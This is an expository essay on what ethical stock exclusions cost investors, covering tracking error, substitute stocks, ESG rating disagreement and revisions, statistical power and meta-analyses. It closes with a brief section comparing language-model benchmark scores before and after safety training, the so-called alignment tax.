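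The measure treats every company as equally risky and unrelated to the others, which is a serious simplification for large technology companies. Their shares often rise and fall together, so owning ten of them spreads risk less than the formula implies. But each may be less risky than a small company. *Rapport 2025* (2026), by Ekspertrådet for Statens pensjonsfond utland, the expert council that advises Norway's finance ministry on the oil fund, notes that an index with a few large companies is not necessarily less diversified. Many leading technology companies have several sources of income because they sell a range of products around the world. The council still recommends that the ministry give priority to monitoring concentration by sector.

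The same report shows that the number of companies can matter little. In 2021 the ministry narrowed the fund's stock benchmark from 98 to 96 percent of the underlying market's value, leaving out many of the smallest companies. The ministry wanted to make the fund simpler to manage, and analyses had indicated that the change would have little effect on expected return and risk.

Excluding one very large company is a much larger bet on how a single company performs. In mid-2025 the 180 companies that Norway had excluded on ethical grounds made up just under 3 percent of the benchmark's value, according to Ekspertrådet for Statens pensjonsfond utland. At about the same time, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft averaged about 2.6 percent each of the fund's shares. Excluding one of them would have removed almost as much of the index as all 180 exclusions did.

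The two exclusions would still have very different effects from year to year. If 180 equally weighted companies made up 3 percent of an index, and their returns relative to the rest each had 30 percent volatility and were uncorrelated, excluding them would create a tracking error of 3% × 30% ÷ √180, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The true figure for Norway's list is higher, because many of the companies are in the same few industries. Excluding a single company with a weight of 2.6 percent and the same volatility would create a tracking error of 0.78 points, because there are no other excluded companies whose returns could offset its own. In about one year in three, the fund without that company would finish at least 0.78 points ahead of or behind the full index.

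## Substitutes: how an optimizer recovers what an exclusion takes away

A fund that excludes a tobacco company has to put the money somewhere else. The simplest method is to scale up every other holding in proportion. The fund can also reoptimize, which means solving the portfolio problem again with only the permitted assets. Reoptimizing usually moves most of the money to companies that resemble the excluded one, so how much of the lost performance it recovers depends on whether such companies exist.

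### An example with three assets

Suppose an investor can buy tobacco, household goods and software stocks. Each group earns 6 percent a year above the risk-free rate on average, with 20 percent volatility, and software has a correlation of 0.2 with each of the others. In the first case tobacco and household goods are close substitutes, with a correlation of 0.9, while in the second their correlation is only 0.2.

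| Portfolio | Sharpe ratio, close substitute | Sharpe ratio, no close substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Best mix of all three | 0.392 | 0.439 |
| Tobacco deleted, the rest scaled up | 0.376 | 0.387 |
| Tobacco deleted, the rest reoptimized | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Return lost after reoptimizing, at 15% volatility | 0.06 points | 0.78 points |

When household goods are a close substitute for tobacco, the best unrestricted portfolio has 26 percent in each and 48 percent in software. Deleting tobacco and scaling up the rest puts 65 percent in software, which is too much. Reoptimizing without tobacco splits the money equally between household goods and software, so household goods take over nearly all of tobacco's share. This avoids almost three quarters of the loss from simply scaling up.

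The first section's formula gives the same answer. The investor can replace each dollar of tobacco with 90 cents of household goods, 2 cents of software and the rest in Treasury bills. That mix follows tobacco's price movements as closely as the permitted assets allow and earns 5.5 of tobacco's 6 points, leaving tobacco with an alpha of 0.5 percent. Without a close substitute, the closest mix earns only 2 points and the alpha is 4 percent. Reoptimizing doesn't help then, because the two remaining groups are equally good and scaling them up already gives them equal shares.

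### Finding substitutes in the stock market

A real fund looks for substitutes among thousands of stocks. It estimates each stock's factor exposures and how the stocks move together, then works out what the excluded companies contributed to the original portfolio. An optimization program then raises the weights of permitted stocks that restore those exposures, keeping the new portfolio's returns as close as possible to the original's.

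In 2021 two researchers at Robeco, a Dutch asset manager, estimated what a fund loses if it skips this step. They picked 11 industries that investors might exclude from a list of 49 American industries: tobacco, beer, weapons, coal, oil, utilities, transportation, mining, gold, soft drinks, and restaurants and hotels. They regressed each industry's monthly returns from 2011 to 2020 on six factors: the market, size, value, profitability, investment and low risk.

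Ten of the 11 industries had a clearly positive combined exposure to the five factors, and weapons had a slightly negative one. The average exposure was 0.81. If each factor earns 3 percent a year, the industries should return about 2.4 percentage points a year more than the market for the same market exposure. They made up about 11 percent of the market, so simply dropping them would lower a fund's expected return by about 0.27 percentage points a year.

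The right substitute depends on the excluded industry. Oil, coal and mining stocks had high exposure to value, so a fund that drops them needs other cheap stocks. Tobacco and beer stocks depended more on profitability and low risk. Steel and telecommunications, which were not on the exclusion list, had similar exposures to some of the excluded industries.

Dropping all 11 industries leaves a portfolio with a combined exposure of about −0.10. To get back to zero, the fund could move 10 percent of its money from stocks with no net exposure to stocks with an exposure of 1. If it had excluded 30 percent of the market with the same average exposure, it would have to move about 35 percent of its money and would have fewer suitable stocks to buy. The Robeco researchers therefore expect substitution to become difficult once exclusions exceed 10 or 20 percent of the market's value. They predicted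 the recovery from the exposures but did not build a substitute portfolio to test it.

They also put a price on tracking error. If the market portfolio has the highest Sharpe ratio available, straying from it adds risk without reward. For a fund with the same market exposure as the index, the equivalent loss of return is

loss = S × (√(σ² + TE²) − σ)

where S is the market's Sharpe ratio, σ its volatility and TE the tracking error. With a market that earns 5 percent above the risk-free rate at 15 percent volatility, a tracking error of 1 percent costs 0.01 percent a year, 3 percent costs 0.10, and 10 percent costs a full percentage point.

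Excluding the 11 industries produced a tracking error of about 0.67 percent, which by this formula costs only 0.005 percent a year. Nearly all of the estimated loss therefore came from the missing factor exposure. Tracking error matters more for funds that keep only a small part of the market. Among sustainable indexes from the index company MSCI, it ranged from 0.2 percent for one that excluded only tobacco to almost 8 percent for one that combined environmental themes. A tracking error of 8 percent implies a loss of about 0.67 percent a year.

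A rule that bans only the worst companies in each industry makes both problems easier to solve, because the fund can replace an oil company with one that behaves better. A ban on the whole industry also removes the closest substitutes.

### How much ethics a small loss can buy

Pedersen and colleagues worked out how to reoptimize for an investor who wants a high average ESG score and has no list of forbidden stocks. In the notation of the first section, the best weights are proportional to

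Ω⁻¹(μ + π(s − s̄))

where s lists the stocks' ESG scores, s̄ is the average score the investor wants, and π is a number that the target determines. The investor pretends that stocks scoring above the target will earn a little more than expected and that stocks below it will earn a little less, and then optimizes as usual. Because Ω contains the covariances, the solution automatically favours high-scoring stocks that can stand in for low-scoring ones.

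These portfolios make up the ESG-efficient frontier from the first section. The curve is flat at its peak, so the first small improvement in the score barely lowers the Sharpe ratio, and later ones lower it more. Pedersen and colleagues measured this with S&P 500 stocks, scoring companies by carbon emissions relative to sales. Moving the portfolio two standard deviations greener lowered the Sharpe ratio by about 3 percent, and moving four lowered it by about 10 percent.

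These portfolios could hold or sell short any stock in the index. For a portfolio with a Sharpe ratio of 0.40 and 15 percent volatility, a 3 percent reduction in that ratio would lower returns by about 0.18 percentage points a year.

### How a screen can lower the ethical score

Pedersen and colleagues then tested what happens when the investor also refuses to trade the worst-scoring stocks. This time they measured governance by accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that it has not yet received in cash. Companies with low accruals tend to report profits cautiously, and their shares had earned higher returns. An investor who used this information expected a Sharpe ratio about 12 percent higher than one who ignored it, and the best portfolio's average governance score was 2.25 standard deviations above that of the average stock.

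Excluding the worst tenth of stocks by governance lowered the governance score of the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio to 1.5, and excluding the worst fifth lowered it to 1. So screening for governance before maximizing the Sharpe ratio would leave an investor with a worse governance score than not screening.

Short selling explains how this can happen. Suppose an investor with $100 sells short $50 of stocks that score −1.5 and uses the proceeds to hold $150 of stocks that score 1. The portfolio's average score is (150 × 1 + (−50) × (−1.5)) ÷ 100 = 2.25. If a screen forbids any position in the low-scoring stocks, the investor has only $100 to put into the high-scoring ones, and the average falls to 1. The short position also gained when the market fell, so without that hedge the investor may not want such a large position in the high-scoring stocks.

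In this example, 0.75 of the 1.25-point fall comes from losing the credit the formula gives for betting against bad companies. Someone who objects to owning those companies may not care about that loss. The other 0.5 comes from having less money invested in good companies.

Excluding the worst fifth of stocks also lowered the attainable Sharpe ratio by more than 25 percent for investors who insisted on a high governance score, compared with the 10 percent or so that the fundamental law predicts. For investors content with a score near zero, the loss was only about half what the law predicts. Investors who wanted a high score lost more because they would have shorted the excluded stocks heavily, and permitted stocks are poor substitutes for those short positions.

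### Excluding half the ratings scale

Lindsey, Pruitt and Schiller (2022) ran a broader test in *The Cost of ESG Investing*, using ratings from seven ESG data providers. They studied American companies larger than the median company on the New York Stock Exchange, with data on fifty characteristics of each, such as size, debt, valuation and recent returns. They used a statistical model to estimate how these characteristics determine each stock's exposure to five common factors. They then used the exposures to build the portfolio with the highest estimated Sharpe ratio, ignoring ESG ratings.

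They then applied ethical rules to this portfolio and scaled each result to 10 percent volatility, so one percentage point of return equals 0.1 in the Sharpe ratio. The table gives average yearly returns from 2010 to 2020. It leaves out S&P Global, which rated too few companies for a useful comparison.

| Rule | Average return, lowest to highest across six providers |
|---|---|
| None | 20.0% |
| Drop every position in companies rated below the median | 17.5–22.2% |
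| Drop holdings of those companies but keep short positions | 14.3–16.8% |
| Keep only companies known to rate above the median | 14.2–17.8% |
| Drop every position in companies outside the top quarter | 15.8–22.8% |
| Drop holdings outside the top quarter but keep short positions | 5.4–12.2% |

The first screen cost little on average, even though Lindsey and colleagues only set the forbidden positions to zero and did not reoptimize. The original portfolio already contained the substitutes, because it held about a thousand stocks and never had more than 2 percent in any of them. Removing a third of the stocks left many others with similar factor exposures.

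The screens reduced performance much more when the investor kept the short positions. A likely reason is that the holdings and short positions had offset each other's risks, and removing only holdings upset that balance. Total holdings minus short positions fell from about 90 percent of the investor's wealth to about 40 percent.

The study also tested ways of tilting the portfolio toward better-rated companies. Pedersen and colleagues' method raised the average rating to the 75th percentile and returned 20.3 to 20.9 percent with the same six providers, compared with 20.9 percent for an equivalent untilted portfolio. Another model adds a bonus to the expected return of well-rated stocks. When the best-rated stock got a bonus 1.2 points a year larger than the worst-rated one, returns were 15.8 to 19.8 percent. Doubling the bonus lowered them to between 10.1 and 16.5 percent. Ethical preferences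 can therefore be costly even with reoptimization if the investor gives them enough weight.

In this study, screening did not lower the ethical score. With MSCI ratings, the average rating rose from the 58th percentile to the 68th when the screen removed all positions in badly rated companies, and to the 75th when it left the short positions in place. The original portfolio had ignored the ratings, so it had no large bet on well-rated companies for the screen to disrupt. The higher score with short positions fits Pedersen and colleagues' explanation, since that portfolio could still bet against badly rated companies, although Lindsey and colleagues read it as evidence against the benefit of short selling.

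Lindsey and colleagues attribute the low cost to disagreement about ethics. In theory, a stock's expected return rises if investors on average dislike the company. But if some investors favour a company that others avoid, their preferences can cancel out and leave its price unchanged. This is plausible because the seven providers' rankings of the same companies were often almost unrelated. If so, a badly rated company offers no extra return for a screened investor to miss, and the screen works much like a random one.

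*ESG Investing Can Cost Nothing (and Why)* (Pruitt, 2024) compares ESG screens with screens that use randomly assigned ESG scores. The threshold for each comparison was the return that 95 percent of the random screens exceeded. The screen based on Asset4's ratings returned 18.4 percent, below its threshold of 18.9 percent. The screen based on KLD's ratings matched its threshold, and the other five exceeded theirs. With seven independent tests, the chance of at least one falling below its threshold by luck is about 30 percent.

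If this explanation is right, the result does not apply to a screen on a trait that most ethical investors agree about, such as making cigarettes. Lindsey and colleagues expect that if rating methods converged, ratings would begin to predict returns and screening by them would have a cost.

Their phrase "can cost nothing" needs qualifying. In an earlier version of the study, screening lowered the return from 14.6 to 12.5 percent. Pruitt told Institutional Investor that the difference was not statistically significant, but it was a seventh of the return, which would matter to a pension fund. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio of about 2 is also unrealistically high, partly because Lindsey and colleagues estimated the model on the same years in which they measured its returns.

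### When a constraint improves the result

All these methods rely on estimates, and bad estimates can lead an optimizer to a much worse portfolio. Jagannathan and Ma (2003), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, studied investors who estimate how stocks move together and then choose the portfolio with the lowest estimated risk. Such portfolios often contain large short positions. Jagannathan and Ma showed that banning short selling can reduce the portfolio's actual risk, even if the truly best portfolio contains large short positions, as Green and Hollifield had earlier argued it may.

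The optimizer tends to sell short the stocks that appear to move most closely with the others. Some of those covariances look high only because of chance in the data, so the optimizer bets most heavily where its estimates are most likely to be wrong. Banning short sales has the same effect on the portfolio as lowering the suspicious covariances before optimizing. (Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang (2019), in *A Note on “Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios”*, corrected an error in one of the paper's proofs.)

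Errors in expected returns can cause the same problem. In the example with close substitutes, suppose the investor wrongly estimates that tobacco earns 7 percent and household goods 5 percent, when both earn 6. The two groups move so closely together that the difference looks like a nearly riskless profit. The optimizer puts 124 percent of the investor's wealth in tobacco, sells short household goods worth 72 percent, and puts the remaining 48 percent in software.

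| Rule | Sharpe ratio the investor expects | Actual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.451 | 0.340 |
| No short sales | 0.421 | 0.386 |
| No tobacco | 0.357 | 0.385 |

Both constraints lower the score the investor expects but raise the one the investor gets. This is consistent with the rule that removing options cannot raise the best expected score, because that rule assumes the optimizer's estimates are correct. With correct estimates, the exclusion lowers the Sharpe ratio from the unrestricted portfolio's 0.392 to 0.387.

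An error of this size is ordinary. Even with 20 years of returns, the estimated difference between two such groups has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The tobacco exclusion would roughly break even if the estimates were half a point apart, and reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 320 years of data.

Other constraints may not help, because they don't block the bets that estimation errors produce. As the first section noted, a required ethical score still lowers the Sharpe ratio on new data. An investor who knows the estimates are unreliable would do better to treat small differences between similar stocks as noise than to exclude tobacco. The optimizer would then avoid the extreme bet, and tobacco would remain available.

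## How studies of ethical investing mismeasure the cost

Lee and colleagues' study of American funds linked each additional screen to a loss of 0.7 percentage points a year, but green American stocks beat polluting ones by almost 8 points a year between 2012 and 2020. Neither figure is believable as the cost or benefit of an ethical rule. For investors who own the whole market, the cost estimates in earlier sections mostly lie between 0.03 and 0.3 points a year. Errors in the ratings, an unusual decade or a poor comparison can easily hide an effect that small.

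### Raters disagree about who is ethical

Researchers often identify ethical companies by their ESG ratings, but rating vendors disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six vendors' ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two vendors' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, whereas credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99. Vendors agreed least about governance, with an average correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for social conduct and 0.53 for the environment.

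To find out why, they sorted the 709 indicators behind the ratings into 64 categories, such as lobbying and labour practices. They scored each company in each category using each vendor's own indicators, then used regressions to estimate how much weight the vendor gave each category. From this they calculated how much each source of disagreement contributes.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share of the total |
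|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One vendor judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits | 56% |
| Scope | One vendor considers lobbying, another ignores it | 38% |
| Weight | Both consider lobbying, but one thinks it matters more | 6% |

Most of the disagreement among vendors would remain even if they agreed on how much each issue matters. Part of the measurement problem is a halo effect, in which a vendor that scores a company highly in one category tends to score it highly in the others too. This effect explains 15 percent of the variation in category scores.

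Errors in ratings make the link between ethics and returns look weaker than it is. Some companies at the top of a noisy ranking don't belong there, and neither do some at the bottom, so the two groups differ less than they should. If the errors are random, a regression of returns on ratings gives

estimated effect = true effect × V ÷ (V + N)

where V is the variance of companies' true conduct and N the variance of the errors. If two vendors make equally large and unrelated errors, V ÷ (V + N) equals the correlation between their ratings. At a correlation of 0.54, a study would find only 54 percent of the true effect. (Wrong answers in a benchmark can blur differences between language models in a similar way.)

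Berg, Koelbel and colleagues (2022), in *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns*, tried to correct for errors in ESG ratings, using seven vendors' ratings of 1,297 companies from 2015 to 2020. They predicted each vendor's rating from the other vendors' ratings, then tested whether the prediction was related to stock returns. Errors that only one vendor makes drop out, because the other vendors' ratings can't predict them. The correction increased the estimated effect by a median factor of 2.1.

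The correction works only if the vendors' errors are unrelated. Vendors that rely on the same company reports, or fill gaps in the data in the same way, may make the same mistakes. Moody's ratings failed a statistical test for such problems in most cases, so the study did not use them as a predictor in those cases.

Correcting for noise also cannot fix an unrepresentative period. The corrected estimates imply that better-rated companies earned higher returns, while theory predicts lower ones if investors like owning these companies. The correction doubled the estimated effect, including any part of it that was due to luck. Berg and colleagues expect the effect to turn negative as more years of data become available.

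A researcher should use the uncorrected estimate to measure the cost to a fund that screens by MSCI's ratings, because the fund also excludes companies that MSCI rates badly by mistake. The corrected estimate is relevant to the cost of excluding companies that really do behave badly.

### Vendors rewrite old ratings

A researcher testing whether investors could have profited from ratings needs the ratings available at the time. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, found that a major vendor, Refinitiv (formerly Asset4), had changed its old scores. They compared copies of its 2011 to 2017 data downloaded in September 2018 and September 2020. In the later copy, the median score was 18 percent lower and the median environmental score was 44 percent lower. Only 70 percent of the entries in the top tenth were the same in both copies.

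The changes also affected the link between scores and returns. In the rewritten data, companies whose shares had done well in a given year tended to have higher environmental and social scores for that year. When the study tested whether these scores predicted later returns, the estimated effect in the original data was almost exactly zero. In the rewritten data, companies that scored one standard deviation higher went on to earn 0.94 percentage points a year more, a statistically significant difference. No investor could have earned that return by following the scores, because the rewritten versions did not exist at the time.

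Most of these changes followed a new scoring method that Refinitiv had announced in 2020. Among other things, it gave companies zero instead of 0.5 on certain measures they did not report. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner suspect a commercial motive, since investors choose vendors partly by how well their ratings predict returns. But if companies that disclosed more also happened to have better returns, penalizing nondisclosure could have strengthened the link between ratings and returns without anyone intending it.

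Smaller changes continued without announcement. Between February 9 and March 23, 2021, Refinitiv changed 86 percent of its scores for 2011 to 2017, although the underlying data had changed for only 6 percent of companies. A Refinitiv spokesperson denied that it had made unannounced changes, according to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?* In January 2021, Refinitiv had begun selling a separate subscription to its scores as they stood on past dates.

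Rewriting scores this way makes ethical investing look more profitable than it was, which can hide a cost. Unlike noise, which only shrinks an effect toward zero, rewritten scores can make an effect appear where there was none.

### High past returns can mean low future returns

When investors come to like an asset more, its price rises and its expected return falls, as with stocks that former boycotters buy back. A study that estimates future returns from past ones can therefore get the sign of the cost wrong.

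*Dissecting Green Returns* (Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor, 2021) illustrates this with two German government bonds. In September 2020 Germany issued a ten-year green bond, which finances environmental spending, with the same payments and maturity date as an existing ordinary bond. On its first day of trading the green bond yielded 1.6 basis points a year less, so anyone who planned to hold it to maturity knew they would earn less than on the ordinary bond. Yet over the next 14 months the green bond lost 1.53 percent, while the ordinary bond lost 1.90 percent.

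The green bond did better because the gap in yields widened from 1.6 to 6.2 basis points. This raised its price premium from about 0.16 percent, with ten years to maturity, to about 0.55 percent, with 8.8 years left, which accounts for the whole difference in returns. It also meant that new buyers gave up more yield than the first buyers had.

Stocks have no fixed payments, so their expected returns are much harder to observe. Pástor and colleagues sorted American stocks by MSCI's environmental ratings from November 2012 to December 2020. The greenest third beat the least green third by 65 basis points a month. They then used two methods to estimate what investors should have expected.

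The first estimate uses the implied cost of capital, the discount rate that makes a company's forecast cash flows worth its current share price. It is the stock equivalent of a bond's yield. By this measure, green stocks had a lower expected return throughout the period, by an average of 1.4 percentage points a year.

The second removes the effect of surprises. Pástor and colleagues measured unexpected changes in newspaper coverage of climate change and found that green stocks tended to beat the others when coverage became more alarming. They then used a regression to estimate that green stocks, which had beaten the others by 65 basis points a month, would have trailed them by 4 basis points a month without surprises about the climate or company earnings.

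That deficit is too small to distinguish from zero. The regression covers only 68 months, and the difference in returns between green and other stocks had a volatility of about 2 percent a month, so the estimate has a standard error of roughly 20 basis points. Although the result is good evidence that green stocks' past lead is a poor guide to their future returns, it only weakly supports the claim that their expected returns are lower.

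*In Search of the True Greenium* (Eskildsen, Ibert and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise estimate, using companies around the world from 2009 to 2022. It measures a company's greenness by the share of its stock that sustainable funds own, and fills in the years before 2018 with a mix of vendors' scores. The implied annual cost of capital is 0.39 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in greenness (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.47). By this estimate, an investor who excludes the least green tenth of companies and holds the rest in equal amounts would lose about 0.07 percentage points a year.

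The narrow interval covers sampling error but not mistakes in the forecasts behind the implied cost of capital. If analysts expect too much profit from oil companies, for example, the method overstates those companies' expected returns. Eskildsen and colleagues report that the result holds when they use simple valuation ratios or option prices instead. Green stocks may also hold up better when climate news is bad. Investors may accept a lower return for that protection, in which case some of the 0.39 points reflects its value rather than a cost of ethics.

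### Fund comparisons measure more than the screen

Comparing an ethical fund with an ordinary one also means comparing their managers, fees and investment styles. The choice of comparison can also change the result. *The Performance of Socially Responsible Investments* (Hornuf and Yüksel, 2022) summarizes a 2008 study of ethical funds around the world by Renneboog and colleagues. The funds lagged their domestic benchmarks in the United States, Britain and many other countries, but in most countries they did about as well as conventional funds, with France, Ireland, Japan and Sweden as exceptions. An index charges no fees and employs no managers, so ethical constraints probably did not cause much of the gap with the benchmarks.

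Comparing ethical funds with conventional ones can also mislead. Hornuf and Yüksel also cite a study of Australian ethical funds by Bauer and colleagues. The funds that invested at home had returns 3.22 percent lower than conventional funds, while those that invested abroad had returns 2.97 percent higher. Ethical rules are unlikely to have opposite effects of that size on the two groups. Differences in markets, investment styles or managers are a more plausible explanation.

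The industries a fund invests in can reverse the result from one year to the next, even when its ethical standards stay the same. Sustainable funds tend to own more technology and healthcare companies and fewer energy, defence and materials companies. Trustnet, a British investment site, reports that this hurt them in many broad fund categories in 2025, when defence and commodities were among the best performers. Morgan Stanley reports that sustainable funds beat traditional ones in the first half of 2026.

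Many funds with an ethical label own much the same stocks as ordinary funds, since the usual screens remove few companies and many labelled funds still own weapons makers. If an exclusion lowers returns by 0.1 percentage points a year but only half the funds in the ethical group apply it, the groups' average returns differ by 0.05 points. A study that finds no difference in returns may therefore have compared funds with very similar holdings.

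Researchers have tried to resolve the conflicting results by combining them in meta-analyses. Hornuf and Yüksel covered 153 studies with 1,047 estimates and found that, on average, ethical investments neither beat nor lagged the market. Revelli and Viviani reached a similar conclusion in *Financial performance of socially responsible investing (SRI)* (2015), which combined 85 studies. *Does Sustainability Generate Better Financial Performance?* (2021) also found no average difference from conventional investing, though a third of the studies it covered reported that ethical investing did better.

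*ESG Ratings and Financial Performance* (2025) lists ten meta-analyses that compare ethical with conventional investing. Seven found no difference, two found that ethical investments did better, and one found that they did slightly worse. These results aren't independent, because the meta-analyses draw on many of the same studies, and those studies often cover the same funds in the same years. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the studies share. If most ethical funds owned a lot of technology stocks while technology was doing well, adding more studies of those funds would produce the same misleading result with a smaller margin of error.

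The differences between studies may be more informative than their average result. Hornuf and Yüksel found that studies were less likely to report that ethical investing did better if they appeared in finance journals or highly regarded ones, or if they adjusted returns for more factors. This may be because careful work removes false gains, an explanation that the finding about factors supports. But Hornuf and Yüksel also describe leading finance journals as conservative, with founders and editors who helped develop standard portfolio theory. These journals may be more likely to publish results that agree with the theory.

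### The data are too short

Suppose a researcher avoids all these errors and compares a screened index with the same index unscreened. The screen has a true cost of 0.1 percentage points a year and creates a tracking error of 1 percent. The t-statistic, which has to reach about 2 for statistical significance, is

t = average yearly gap ÷ tracking error × √(number of years)

After 20 years the expected value of t is only 0.1 ÷ 1 × √20, or 0.45. It takes 400 years to reach 2, and even then the researcher would have only about an even chance of a significant result, because luck could push the measured gap above or below the true one. For an 80 percent chance, the study would have to run for almost 800 years.

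The table gives the number of years it takes for the expected t-statistic to reach 2.

| Tracking error | Cost of 0.03 points a year | Cost of 0.1 points | Cost of 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 178 | 16 | 2 |
| 1% | 4,444 | 400 | 44 |
| 3% | 40,000 | 3,600 | 400 |

Using monthly instead of yearly returns doesn't make the estimate of the performance gap more precise. There are 12 times as many observations, but the average monthly gap is only a twelfth of the yearly one, while volatility falls only by a factor of √12, so the effects cancel out. Adding more funds doesn't help much either if they exclude the same companies, because even a thousand tobacco-free funds all reflect the same history of the tobacco industry.

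The relevant tracking error for Norway's loss of 0.03 points a year is the volatility of the gap in returns between the fund's benchmark and the same index with the excluded companies put back. The fund's usual tracking error doesn't include this volatility.

The Robeco study in the previous section allows a rough estimate of the tracking error from Norway's exclusions. In that study, excluding industries that made up 11 percent of the market created a tracking error of 0.67 percent, so the gap between those industries' combined return and the return of the rest of the market had a volatility of about 6 percent. Norway's exclusions made up just under 3 percent of its benchmark in mid-2025. If the excluded companies' combined return varied as much relative to the rest of the benchmark, excluding them created a tracking error of about 0.18 percent.

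At that rate, a cost of 0.03 points would take almost 150 years of data to reach a t-statistic of 2. With 20 years of data, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a cost of about 0.11 points a year to a gain of about 0.05. The reported loss may be exactly what happened, but it is consistent with an expected cost of zero or one more than three times as large.

The same problem affects tests that find no cost. *ESG Ratings and Financial Performance* built twenty ethical portfolios of Eurozone stocks, using different ratings, strategies and thresholds, and followed them from January 2019 to December 2023. None did significantly better or worse than conventional investments. The study concludes that investors can follow their ethics without sacrificing performance. But over five years, a portfolio with a tracking error of 3 percent would have to lag by about 2.6 points a year for the difference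 to be statistically significant. The result rules out a very large cost but is consistent with all the estimates for index investors in earlier sections.

Better methods can reduce the amount of data needed. A portfolio's prices and factor exposures contain information about its expected return that its past returns alone do not. Using this information, Eskildsen and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.39 points with a margin of less than 0.1. They note that one earlier estimate based on past returns had a confidence interval more than 5 points wide. However, relying on the more precise estimate requires trusting a model of what investors expect.

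### Counting studies instead of measuring effects

The most cited evidence that ethical conduct is profitable is a 2015 survey of more than 2,000 studies by Gunnar Friede, Timo Busch and Alexander Bassen. About 90 percent of the studies found a non-negative relationship between ESG conduct and corporate financial performance, and a large majority found a positive one, according to IR Impact's *Largest-ever analysis of ESG investment studies sees ‘well-founded’ relation to profit*.

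The survey relies partly on vote counting, which sorts studies by whether their results are significantly positive, significantly negative or neither. This method is poor at detecting small effects. Suppose a screen costs 0.1 points a year with a tracking error of 1 percent, and 100 researchers each study a different ten-year history. On average, about five would find a significant loss, one would find a significant gain and 94 would find neither. A vote count would show that 95 percent of studies found no harm, even though the screen lowered the expected return in all of them.

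Low statistical power cannot explain why so many results were positive. One possible reason is that corporate financial performance includes profits as well as share returns. Good conduct may raise a company's profits, but investors gain nothing extra if the share price already reflects the higher profits. Profitable companies can also afford more safety training and pollution control, so profits may cause good conduct. *Does Sustainability Generate Better Financial Performance?* contrasts its finding about investment returns with the more favourable results in management research and industry reports.

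Selective publication may be another reason. The survey included studies written for a commercial audience, and Friede worked for Deutsche Asset and Wealth Management, an investment firm. Companies that sell ethical funds have a reason to publicize favourable results and leave others unpublished. Academics have a similar incentive, since journals tend to prefer significant findings to inconclusive ones.

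Researchers can also produce a significant result by testing many versions of the same question. If there is no effect, 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level will give at least one significant result 64 percent of the time. Eskildsen and colleagues repeated the usual tests of green stocks' past returns with many scores and methods. Some results were significant on their own, but none were after they adjusted for the number of tests. They suggest that multiple testing helps explain why so many published findings are significant in both directions.

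Selective publication can exaggerate a cost as well as hide it. In the example of 100 researchers, a result is significant only if the measured gap is at least 0.62 points a year. If journals printed only the significant results, most would correctly report a loss, but each reported loss would be at least six times the true cost.

### What a sound measurement needs

Norway's comparison of two indexes avoids most of these problems, although it gives no margin of error. Lindsey and colleagues also changed only the ethical rule while keeping the same forecasts, but they did not test the result on new data. A sound measurement of what an exclusion costs should have:

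- The same optimizer in both cases, so that a difference in skill, fees or style doesn't count as a cost of the exclusion.
- The same inputs, including forecasts and ratings as they stood when the optimizer would have used them.
- One run with the constraint and one without, with the optimizer free to find the best permitted substitutes.
- A cost stated with its margin of error, which should make clear whether the figure is what the exclusion cost in one period or what it can be expected to cost in future.

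## Language models: what alignment training costs in capability

Researchers can measure an alignment tax more directly than the cost of a stock exclusion, because they can give a language model the same test before and after alignment training. Reported losses range from nothing to more than 25 points on a 100-point benchmark, depending on the skill tested and the training method. Findings differ on whether the tax shrinks as models grow, and many of the losses are too small for the benchmarks to detect reliably.

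### Scores before and after training

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, measured the alignment tax, the capability a model loses through safety training, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This open model from Alibaba already followed instructions and has 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained it on 10,000 safety examples using several methods, including imitation, which teaches a model to reproduce good answers, and preference training, which teaches it to favour the better of two answers.

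In the table, StrongREJECT measures how well the model resists harmful requests, IFEval measures whether it follows checkable instructions such as a word limit, and MMLU measures its academic knowledge. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Safety training | StrongREJECT | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| Preference | 63.6 | 63.2 | 73.4 |
| Imitation | 90.5 | 57.3 | 72.0 |
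| Imitation, then preference | 95.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| Imitation, with conflicting changes removed | 87.4 | 63.0 | 73.2 |

Preference training appears to reduce capability very little, but the resulting model was much less safe than the one trained by imitation. A fair comparison holds safety fixed or shows the whole tradeoff between safety and capability, as the ESG-efficient frontier does for portfolios. The result also depends on the model. The same preference training lowered the IFEval score of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 26 points.

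Most of the loss from imitation seems to have come from the method, since a different method (last row) reached nearly the same safety while losing 1.3 points on IFEval instead of 7. Training changes the parameters in small steps, and a step that makes the model safer can make it worse at something else. Sun, Zhang and colleagues used a few hundred general examples to estimate which changes affect the model's other skills, then removed those changes from each safety step. For example, if a safety step would raise one parameter by 3 and lower another by 1, and the other skills depend only on the second parameter, the method keeps the first change and drops the second. A measured tax therefore applies to one training method, and a better method may reduce it.

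### Early results and the alignment bonus

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews the early measurements of how alignment affects capability. Askell and colleagues (2021) used a prompt rather than retraining their models. They placed a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before each question and found that large models lost little performance. One exception was Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the loss did not depend on model size.

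OpenAI trained InstructGPT, released in 2022, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. The model got worse on some public language tests, apparently because it forgot some of what it had learned from ordinary text. Mixing some of that earlier training back in greatly reduced the losses but did not remove them all.

Bai and colleagues (2022) applied similar training to models of different sizes. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost capability, while those with 13 and 52 billion improved on tests that included no worked examples. Researchers called this improvement an alignment bonus.

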